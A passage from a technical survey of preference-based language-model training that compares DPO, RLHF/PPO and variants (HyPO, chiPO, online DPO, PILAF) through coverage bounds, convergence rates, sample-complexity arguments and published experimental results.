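The probability ratio therefore only needs to stay below some C_KL for policies within this distance. If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses, the loss in the true KL-regularised objective is at most proportional to C_KL × ε. For DPO, the corresponding bound is C_glo × ε, and C_KL is never larger than C_glo.

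An example with three responses shows that DPO needs the strong coverage condition. Suppose the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability, β = 1, and the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. Then y₁ and y₂ each have about 1% less probability than they should, and the remainder goes to y₃. The implicit reward is accurate to within 0.01 on every response the reference policy can produce, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

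Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output this policy. The objection has some force because, although the policy minimises the DPO loss by getting the gap between y₁ and y₂ exactly right, there is no evident reason why an optimiser that starts at the reference policy would reach it. In a model with a separate score for each response, DPO training on A, B and C would leave D's score unchanged, and D's probability would fall from 0.00100 to 0.00097. Kim and colleagues likewise find that a gradient step does not act on a response outside the data, which they describe as a flat region of the loss.

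Language models share parameters between responses, however, and likelihood displacement can shift probability to text that no rater has seen. The counterexample is best read as showing that the loss does not prevent this. The proof doesn't establish how often it happens, which depends on the network and optimiser. The infinite penalty also arises only because the counterexample uses a zero probability, whereas a language model gives every string some positive probability.

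Gopalan and colleagues add that DPO can fail even with good coverage, since in their one-parameter example it can end up worse than a uniform reference policy. This is consistent with the positive result for DPO, which assumes a small error in the implicit reward. A policy class that cannot represent the reward may contain no policy with an error that small.

The guarantee for RLHF also has a weakness, because the separation between C_KL and C_glo matters only when rewards are modest compared with β. With R = 10 and β = 1, the KL bound is 20, but a policy that always answers D has a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the reference, so C_KL is 1,000, the same as C_glo. The earlier example of reward exploitation, in which a mistaken reward of 10 led the policy to answer D 89% of the time, is well within this bound.

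### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues note that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one first removed every policy with a KL divergence above 2R/β. They approximate this with *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. The reference-free loss in *Beyond RLHF* has a similar penalty. Both groups trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results.

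| Experiment | Method | KL from reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Song and colleagues, 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |
| *Beyond RLHF*, 2.8B | DPO | 64.4 | 47.3% |
| | Reference-free loss with KL penalty | 31.4 | 49.1% |
| *Beyond RLHF*, 6.9B | DPO | 54.5 | 55.6% |
| | Reference-free loss with KL penalty | 24.2 | 59.0% |

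The penalty clearly keeps the policy closer to the reference, and win rates rise by two to six points. Comparing HyPO with DPO is the cleaner test of the penalty, because the reference-free loss also differs from DPO in other ways. When Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, DPO lowered the model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

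Distance from the reference policy explains only part of the difference between these methods and RLHF. In the 6.9B experiment, RLHF won 82.0% of its comparisons even though it ended with a KL divergence of 24.4, almost the same as that of the reference-free loss. Staying closer to the reference policy therefore does not explain the other 23 points.

### What online DPO changes

Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy, or from a distribution built from it, obtains a label, and updates the policy with the DPO loss. Any bad response that becomes common will therefore appear in the comparisons. If D reached a probability of 10%, about 19% of new pairs would contain it, raters would reject it, and its probability would fall.

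The method covers the responses the policy produces, which may differ from those an ideal policy would produce. It will probably miss an excellent answer that the policy gives once in a million samples.

In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round also replaces the reference policy with the latest policy. This changes the objective, so the regularisation and the optimum depend on the number of rounds as well as β. Two exact rounds with β = 1 multiply the original reference probabilities by e^(2r), as does a single round with β = 0.5. In the example with A, B and C, the probability of C is 53% after one round and 80% after two.

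Online training requires generating and labelling new responses. The standard online experiments in Tang, Guo and colleagues' *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) ran for 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, so one run used 128,000 labelled pairs and 256,000 generated responses. People could hardly label pairs that quickly, so a preference model trained on recorded comparisons supplied the labels.

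Generating and labeling responses during training gives up part of the simplicity that made likelihood objectives attractive. Training still doesn't need a value function or importance weights, but it must generate text and usually needs a second model to judge it. As in two-stage RLHF, the policy can exploit a learned judge's mistakes. HyPO is an intermediate case because it must generate text but doesn't need labels for it.

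### Experiments on the source of the pairs

Tang and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of fresh samples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs. In the online runs, they used the pairs to train a preference model the same size as the policy, which then labelled the policy's own samples. Both used the IPO loss, so neither involved a policy gradient.

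At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online runs generally had higher win rates than the offline runs, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. They used one fixed configuration, while the offline results came from a search over learning rates, β and training length.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because its data covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on the same responses and labels in a different order. This closed little of the gap with online training on three of the four datasets and came close to closing it only on the chat data. Light shuffling did no harm at first, but heavier shuffling made the results much worse.

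Coverage of the whole dataset therefore can't be the full explanation, at least for IPO. This may not hold for other losses, because IPO has a different optimum on a mixture of pairs from the entire run than on pairs sampled at the end. With a simpler loss that only raised the winner's probability, training on shuffled data matched online training. Larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of the three tasks tested, which fits the finding that a restricted policy has to trade off fitting some pairs against fitting others.

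Response quality mattered less than one might expect. Training on pairs in which both responses came from the final, strongest online policy improved the starting policy only slightly. The best datasets included at least one response from the starting policy in each pair. A dataset of only strong responses doesn't cover the weaker ones the policy currently gives, so training on it does not teach the policy to avoid them.

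A later study, *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), complicates the case for fresh samples. It trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either recorded responses from UltraFeedback or the model's own responses. The same small preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

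| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Recorded | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Recorded | Recorded | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Recorded | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Recorded | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from recorded ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from recorded ones, but after training on recorded pairs, it gained more from its own. Phi-2 did slightly better with recorded pairs throughout.

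Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that does not yet write the kinds of responses people like first needs diverse pairs from other sources, then benefits more from high-quality pairs of its own responses. In this experiment, they assigned models to stages using the same win rates that the stages are meant to explain, so the table illustrates the idea more than it tests it. They also propose estimating a model's stage by checking whether the recorded responses or the model's own are closer to the distribution that the raters' preferences imply.

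The disagreement with Tang and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because they had fine-tuned their starting policy on both responses from every recorded pair, so the recorded data already resembled the policy's output. Zephyr had to change more from its starting policy. Its own samples covered the responses it was likely to produce, but apparently included too few good ones to learn from.

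### Pessimism and stronger penalties

Some of the coverage requirement comes from the method and not from the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the reference policy covers a particular policy π by

$$\mathcal C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

In the example with A, B, C and D, this is 1.75 for the intended optimum and 1,000 for a policy that always answers D. A method with an *all-policy* guarantee needs more data as the largest value in the class grows. One with a *single-policy* guarantee needs data in proportion to the value for the policy it is meant to match, so a bad and poorly covered alternative does no harm. Single-policy guarantees usually come from *pessimism*, which scores each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data.

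The coefficient is useful because it limits the damage from reward errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}$$

Penalising 𝒞^π therefore acts as pessimism. Up to constants, 𝒞^π is the χ² divergence from the reference policy. This divergence grows with the probability ratio between the policy and the reference, whereas KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm.

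Huang and colleagues build this into DPO with χPO. They replace log z in the loss with z + log z, where z is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which corresponds to adding the χ² and KL penalties. They keep the logarithm because a χ² penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the formula linking policy to reward then no longer holds. They also clip very large differences between the preferred and rejected responses' terms in the loss.

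The effect is easy to see when D has a mistaken reward of 10 and the other rewards are correct:

| Penalty | β | Optimal probability of C | Optimal probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 6% | 89% |
| KL | 2 | 32% | 9% |
| χ² and KL | 1 | 34% | 0.8% |
| χ² and KL | 0.25 | 69% | 3% |

With the combined penalty, the policy can strongly favour C without mistakenly favouring D, because when rewards range from 0 to R, the probability of any response can grow by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the limit is e^(R/β).

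Their main theorem gives χPO a single-policy guarantee. With a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π by at most an amount proportional to √(𝒞^π/n), where n is the number of preference pairs. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, response pairs sampled from the reference policy, a policy class that contains the regularised optimum, and a limit on how much implicit rewards can differ.

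χPO relies heavily on that limit when a response appears in no comparison. Its loss on comparisons among only A, B and C still does not determine D's probability. But in the policy with D at 90%, the implicit rewards of D and A differ by 910 under χPO and by only 10 under DPO (with β = 1), so a limit of 20 excludes that policy under χPO but allows it under DPO.

The bound in this guarantee includes a factor of e^(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO is a popular shortcut, but it gives a single-policy guarantee only if the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and language models don't satisfy this. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their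 repeated self-play version of χPO needs a stronger coverage condition in that setting.

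## How fast training and estimation converge

χPO's guarantee improves with the number of preference pairs, provided that training finds the minimum of the loss. "Convergence" can refer to either part of that statement. An optimiser converges when repeated steps bring the policy to the minimum of a given loss. An estimate converges when more preference pairs bring that minimum closer to the target. A method can do one quickly and the other slowly. If the data leave the reward gaps uncertain by 0.5, a faster optimiser only gets sooner to a policy that is wrong by about that much.

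### Exact policy gradients

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study the simplest case. There are finitely many responses, each response y has its own score θ_y, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient is exact, so it averages over every response instead of a sample. With learning rate η, each step is

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y + \eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

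Without regularisation, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is proportional to 1/t, and Mei and colleagues prove that this update can't improve on that by more than a constant factor. The best policy always gives the best response, but reaching it would take an infinite score, and the steps shrink as the policy gets more certain. With two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and η = 0.4, a policy that starts at 50% needs about 135 steps to give the better response 99% of the time and about 1,270 steps to reach 99.9%.

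An entropy bonus makes the best scores finite, and the error then falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Optimisation theorists call this a *linear* rate, although the error falls exponentially. The KL penalty used in preference training has the same effect, since

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

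This is an entropy-regularised problem with an adjusted reward. So in this simple setting, the policy-gradient stage of RLHF has a linear rate too.

The fraction of the error that each step is guaranteed to remove equals ηβ times the probability of the policy's least likely response. In the usual example with A, B and C and β = 1, setting η = 1 removes at least 18% of the error in the scores at every step. Adding a response D with a reward of 0 and a reference probability of 0.001 lowers the guarantee to about 0.04% per step. For text, the guarantee is practically zero because the rarest strings have extremely small probabilities. Actual training may be faster, since the bound also covers errors in the scores of responses that hardly affect the objective.

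Some of the slowness is real, though. Mei and colleagues ran the unregularised update on three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, from two similar starting points:

| Starting probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | Close to the best policy after 100 steps |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | More than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best response |

In the second run, the middle response starts with five times the probability of the best one, and its probability rises faster despite its lower reward. The best response catches up only once the worst one's probability is close to zero.

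Convergence can be much slower when a problem involves several decisions in a row. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct examples in which, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy, the number of steps needed to converge grows doubly exponentially with the effective horizon. The effective horizon is roughly how many decisions ahead the rewards still matter. Their examples have no regularisation, and they suggest adding it or changing the update rule. A language model also makes a long series of decisions, one per token, but this worst-case result doesn't show that training on ordinary text is this slow.

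### Noisy gradients and neural networks

These proofs depend on an inequality that connects the size of the gradient to how much the policy could still improve:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\|\;\ge\;\pi(y^*)\,\big(r(y^*)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

Here y* is the best response. As long as its probability stays above zero, the gradient cannot vanish before the policy is optimal. Mei and colleagues show that exact gradients keep this probability above some positive level.

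Starting from equal probabilities prevents the slow escape when gradients are exact, but Mei and colleagues warn that it is not enough when sampling makes them noisy. An unlucky batch can lower the probability of the best response, which then appears in fewer later batches, so the policy has fewer chances to recover. With a fixed learning rate, noise also keeps the policy moving around the optimum instead of converging to it.

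The inequality fails for neural networks because it assumes that training can raise the best response's score without changing the other scores. The one-parameter policy with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 is a counterexample. Its exact gradient is zero at the uniform policy even though the same family contains better policies, so no convergence rate proved for policies with a separate score for each response can hold for this family.

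Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, go one step beyond separate scores, to rewards and log-probabilities that are weighted sums of features. They prove linear rates for both methods. With n preference pairs, the bounds after t steps shrink as follows, constants aside:

| Training stage | Bound |
|---|---|
| Reward model | (1 − 1/n)^t |
| Policy gradient | e^(−t)/β |
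| DPO | (1 − β/n)^t/β |

With 10,000 pairs and β = 0.1, cutting the bound by a factor of e takes about 10,000 steps on the full dataset for the reward model, about 100,000 for DPO, and one for the policy-gradient stage. The policy-gradient figure is for a rescaled gradient, close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the natural policy gradient. It also assumes at least as many features as there are combinations of a prompt in the data and a possible response. With 10^470 possible responses, no language model can satisfy this assumption, though Nika and colleagues call it unrestrictive.

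### DPO under different samplers

DPO's optimisation rate depends on which responses people compare. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, again give each response its own score and use exact gradients. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training starts at the reference policy. They measure the error as the largest difference between a true reward gap Δr and the policy's implicit gap Δr̂.

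If training compares all pairs of responses equally often, this error is at most 0.588^t after t steps, a linear rate whose constant doesn't depend on the number of responses. A policy gradient multiplies each response's update by its probability, so it adjusts rare responses slowly. Uniform comparisons avoid this by weighting all responses equally. But training can't compare all possible texts equally often, and when a language model generates the pairs, training is again slow to adjust rare responses.

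Shi, Zhou and Du then improve on the linear rate by changing the sampler. Each pair pushes the implicit gap by an amount that depends on

$$\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\;\approx\;\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)\,(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at an implicit gap of 0 and 0.197 at a gap of 1, so different pairs correct their errors at different speeds and no single learning rate suits them all. If the sampler draws each pair with probability proportional to 1/σ′(Δr̂), the slopes cancel. The right learning rate then removes the whole first-order error in one step and leaves only a remainder proportional to its square.

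A simple identity shows how to build such a sampler:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

The constant 2 comes from drawing both responses uniformly. For the exponential terms, the sampler draws one response with probability proportional to e^(r̂) and the other proportional to e^(−r̂), so it pairs a response the policy favours with one it disfavours. Mixing the two kinds of pair in the right proportion gives the required weights. Convergence is then quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

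| Steps | Bound with uniform pairs | Bound with mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

Shi, Zhou and Du also prove that uniform pairs cannot do better than a linear rate in an example with three responses.

The advantage of mixed sampling matters less when the labels are noisy. If limited data leave the gaps uncertain by 0.1, uniform pairs bring the optimisation error below that level in five steps and mixed pairs in three. Gradient noise also limits the accuracy that the theory guarantees. Suppose the noise in one step changes each implicit reward by a random amount of typical size s. If s is below 1/576, mixed sampling is guaranteed to bring the root-mean-square error in the gaps down to 14s, but no lower. The practical version of the sampler also has to reject some pairs with large implicit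 gaps. Shi, Zhou and Du leave open whether a corresponding guarantee holds for uniform pairs.

They adapted the sampler to language models and trained for three rounds on two sets of prompts, using a reward model to supply the labels. On Safe-RLHF prompts, the policy trained with this sampler beat the reference policy in 80.7% of comparisons, against 78.3% when training used pairs from the current policy and 73.3% when it used pairs from the reference policy. On the other set the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, with a standard deviation of about one point. Most of the gain over reference-policy pairs therefore came from using fresh samples. The same reward model scored the results, so these figures measure how well each sampler optimises that model's preferences, not whether people would agree.

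### The PILAF sampler

In *PILAF* (2025), Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the same identity but replace the uniform draws with draws from the current policy. PILAF stands for "policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback". Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from π_θ. In the others, one response comes from each of

$$\pi^{+}\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{\hat r},\qquad \pi^{-}\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{-\hat r}$$

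π⁺ exaggerates what training has changed so far, while π⁻ moves part of the way back to the reference policy.

With these pairs and a suitable weight on each prompt, the DPO gradient matches the gradient of the RLHF objective up to a second-order error. Online DPO can therefore approximate an exact policy gradient on the raters' own reward without fitting a separate reward model.

How good the imitation is depends on the scale of the rewards. The exact gradient moves each pair in proportion to Δr − Δr̂. PILAF replaces this with (σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂))/σ′(Δr̂), up to a common factor for the prompt:

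| True gap | Implicit gap | Exact gradient | PILAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.18 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | −27.3 |

When the gaps are small, the two nearly agree. A large true gap that the policy has yet to learn gets less than half the correction it should. A large implicit gap with no matching true gap gets a correction almost seven times too strong, because the sampler draws such pairs often. Shi and colleagues, who compare restricted reward and policy classes, warn that training could even diverge. At the start of training, the coefficient in their error bound is about 0.9 when rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 1,150 when they range from 0 to 4.

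The version that Feng and colleagues run on language models takes some shortcuts. It chooses between the two kinds of pair by a coin flip, instead of computing the correct proportion, and applies the formulas for π⁺ and π⁻ one token at a time. Generating a pair costs about 1.5 times as much as ordinary sampling. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1 on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human raters. The results for online DPO were:

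| Source of pairs | Reward | KL from reference | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

PILAF reached about the same reward as ordinary sampling while staying closer to the reference policy. In a second experiment, which collected pairs in large rounds, it matched the other methods' final rewards with around 40% less training. The reward model again both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so these experiments test optimisation on a known reward, which is also the subject of the theorem.

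### How many comparisons each method needs

Suppose now that the optimiser works perfectly and only the number of preference pairs, n, is limited. Nika and colleagues compare the methods by how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible. Their reward has d_R unknown feature weights and their policy has d_P. Leaving out constants, coverage and a term for the bias that the KL penalty causes, the shortfalls are of order

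$$\text{two-stage RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

With 1,000 weights in each model and β = 0.1, these come to:

| Preference pairs | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

RLHF has the smaller bound up to 100,000 preference pairs, and DPO has the smaller bound after that. If the reward needs fewer weights than the policy, the crossover comes later. Nika and colleagues add that language models usually have more parameters than preference pairs, and conclude that this favours RLHF. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a shortfall can never exceed 1. With fewer pairs than weights, both bounds are above 1, so we can't use them to determine which method is better.

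DPO's faster rate for large n is also somewhat doubtful. At a fixed β, the KL-regularised objective is flat near its optimum, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective very little. In the example with A, B and C and β = 1, overestimating C's reward by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.000012. The reduction is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. If the reward model's squared error is of order d_R/n, two-stage RLHF should lose only about d_R/(βn), the same rate as DPO. The square-root rate matters when β is very small or the analysis doesn't use this flatness.

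Feng and colleagues obtain a d/n rate for the KL-regularised objective with PILAF, whatever the true reward, if the policy class contains the optimum and n is large. Shi and colleagues note that when the reward and the log-probabilities are weighted sums of the same features, both methods estimate the same weights from the same labels and need the same number of pairs.

### A two-token task with a sparse reward

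Shi and colleagues find one in how language models build responses token by token. In their task, each response has two tokens, a and b. The reward for the first token is a weighted sum of d features, with only k nonzero weights. Fitting a reward model requires finding those k weights.

A policy has to learn more, because its target for the first token also includes the soft average value of what the reference policy would generate next. This value can depend on all d features even though the reward for the first token does not. The proof fixes the weights for the second token to isolate the problem of learning the first.

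The mean squared errors in the reward gaps are, constants aside:

| What is estimated | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | Maximum likelihood | d/n |
| Reward model | Search limited to k nonzero weights | k log d/n |
| Reward model | Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | √(k log d/n) |

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 50 matter, k ln d is about 345, so DPO needs about 2.9 times as many pairs as the best reward estimator. The ratio rises to 29 if only five features matter and falls to 1 if about 145 do. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which a fine-tuned reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, so 50 in 1,000 is plausible.

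The better rate requires an estimator that is given the number of nonzero weights and searches for the best set of them. With 50 nonzero weights out of 1,000, there are about 10^85 sets to search. The penalty on absolute weights is practical, but its guarantee is too weak to show an advantage over DPO. With these numbers, its bound is below d/n only for fewer than about 2,900 pairs, while the proof that DPO cannot beat d/n needs on the order of d² pairs, or a million. At a million pairs, the root-mean-square errors would be about 0.03 for DPO and 0.02 for the exhaustive search, again ignoring constants, so both methods would estimate the reward well.

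The construction of the example also favours reward modelling, since the reward is sparse but the reference policy keeps DPO's target from being sparse. If the reference policy's second token were equally good after every first token, the extra value would be a constant and DPO's target would be sparse too. A learner who knew the reward for the second token could calculate the extra value from the reference policy and subtract it, though this comes close to fitting a reward model. The proof doesn't cover responses of three or more tokens, but Shi and colleagues expect the same difficulty there.

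One experiment tested data efficiency by training GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. A separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. This supports the general claim that reward models need less data. It can't confirm the sparse-reward explanation, because the reward model was trained in the ordinary way, without searching for a small set of features. Implicit rewards also generalise poorly to new wordings, which would produce the same result.

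### The curvature of the loss

The number of pairs needed also depends on the size of the gap. Feng and colleagues show that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins, and grows with the difference between the two responses' gradients. The most useful pairs therefore contain responses that are about equally good but differ in content. Estimating a single gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels if the true gap is 0, 950 if it is 2 and 15,000 if it is 5.

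The same factor p(1 − p) is the curvature of the logistic loss. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contains a general form of the relation, for comparisons of whole sequences of actions:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;\alpha\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r)^2\big]$$

The constant α reflects the lowest curvature over the range of gaps. Where the curve is flat, a policy can have almost optimal loss but badly wrong gaps. An excess loss of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.09 around a gap of 0, but about 0.5 around a gap of 5. This flatness is one source of the exponential constant in the 1/n theorem of *Beyond RLHF*.

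In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (ICML 2025), Agarwal, Dann and Marinov bound the KL divergence between the best policy for a given preference loss and the policy that training finds. The bound tightens as the loss's curvature increases. IPO's squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of DPO's logistic loss fades as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. In a summarisation experiment, the squared loss did better than the logistic loss, as they had predicted. Removing the reference policy from the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse.

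Curvature is a reasonable explanation for the first result, but the experiment changes the target as well as the curvature. IPO fits a win rate on a linear scale, while DPO fits log-odds. If raters compare one pair 100 times, both losses are lowest at a value computed from the same observed share of wins, so neither uses more information from the labels. Suppose the true preference is 99.3%, a log-odds gap of 5. There is a 51% chance that all 100 labels agree, in which case the best DPO gap is infinite. IPO's best gap stays finite, and one dissenting label barely changes it. The squared loss is easier to fit here because its target is less sensitive to rare labels, but this doesn't show whether that target gives a better policy.

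Other work favors the logarithmic loss. *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies fitted Q-iteration, a method that repeatedly predicts the future cost of each action from recorded data. When the best achievable cost is small, log loss has a better bound than the usual 1/√n for squared loss, because it gives more weight to observations near 0 and 1, where noise is low.

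The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The curvature of log loss at its minimum is 1/(p(1 − p)) with respect to the predicted probability p, but p(1 − p) with respect to the log-odds. At p = 99.3%, these are about 150 and 0.007. Fitted Q-iteration uses the predicted value, and the loss curves sharply as that value changes. DPO instead adds the log-odds to the reference policy's log-probabilities, and the loss is nearly flat in the log-odds when the preference is strong.

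## Comparisons on language models

Published comparisons of DPO and PPO disagree. The first, in 2023, favoured DPO, while two larger ones in 2024 favoured PPO. Part of the reason is that the methods differ in more than their objectives. PPO also uses a reward model and responses generated during training, sometimes to extra prompts, and each method has its own settings to tune.

### DPO's early lead

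Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier both to label the preference pairs and to score the results. Across 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It outperformed even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so reward-model error cannot explain that version's lower reward. Since no policy can exceed the reward of the exact optimum at the same KL divergence, PPO had failed to optimise its objective fully.

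Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in 61% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the win rates against the reference summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The researchers barely tuned β for DPO, so better settings might have widened its lead.

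"Direct Preference Optimization" did not include a working PPO model in its dialogue experiment. The existing PPO model it tested did no better than an untuned Pythia model, so the paper instead compared DPO with the response that a reward model ranked highest among 128 samples.

The summarisation result also depends on the sampling temperature. PPO did best at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and got much worse at high temperatures. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), PPO's win rate on the same task instead fell as the temperature decreased, probably because training had sampled at temperature 1. DPO improved at lower temperatures in that study, so testing at a single temperature can favour either method.

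### What tuning PPO changes

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO's poor academic results came from poor tuning. They started with a basic PPO set-up and added three changes in turn: rescaling each batch's advantages (the amounts by which responses beat the baseline), using larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one.

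| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory coding problems | Competition coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The dialogue column uses Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the coding columns use Code Llama with 34 billion. A coding problem counts as solved if any of five generated programs passes the tests. The basic set-up would have looked successful on dialogue alone, but it more than halved the starting model's coding score. A moving reference also changes the KL-regularised objective, so the last step is not purely an improvement in optimisation.

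On dialogue, DPO scored 0.611. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs and labels them with a reward model, scored 0.678. In a GPT-4 evaluation on 100 prompts, PPO won 42 comparisons against ordinary DPO, lost 30 and tied 28. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

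The safety results depended heavily on the starting policy and the data. DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO on new preference pairs raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.6% from the same safety-tuned start and was much more helpful than iterative DPO, scoring 4.47 against −2.96 on a separate reward model.

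PPO's widest lead was on programming contests:

| Training | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, PPO's reward came from running test cases on the policy's latest programs, not from a learned reward model. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. They trained PPO for up to 16 passes over the data, but DPO for only one because its performance was deteriorating. They varied DPO's batch size and β but report a single learning rate, so more tuning might have reduced the deterioration.

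PPO didn't always help on code either. After PPO, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly below the starting model's 30.0%. After iterative DPO, it solved 20.9%, even though that method used the same test cases to label its samples.

### The same labels for both methods

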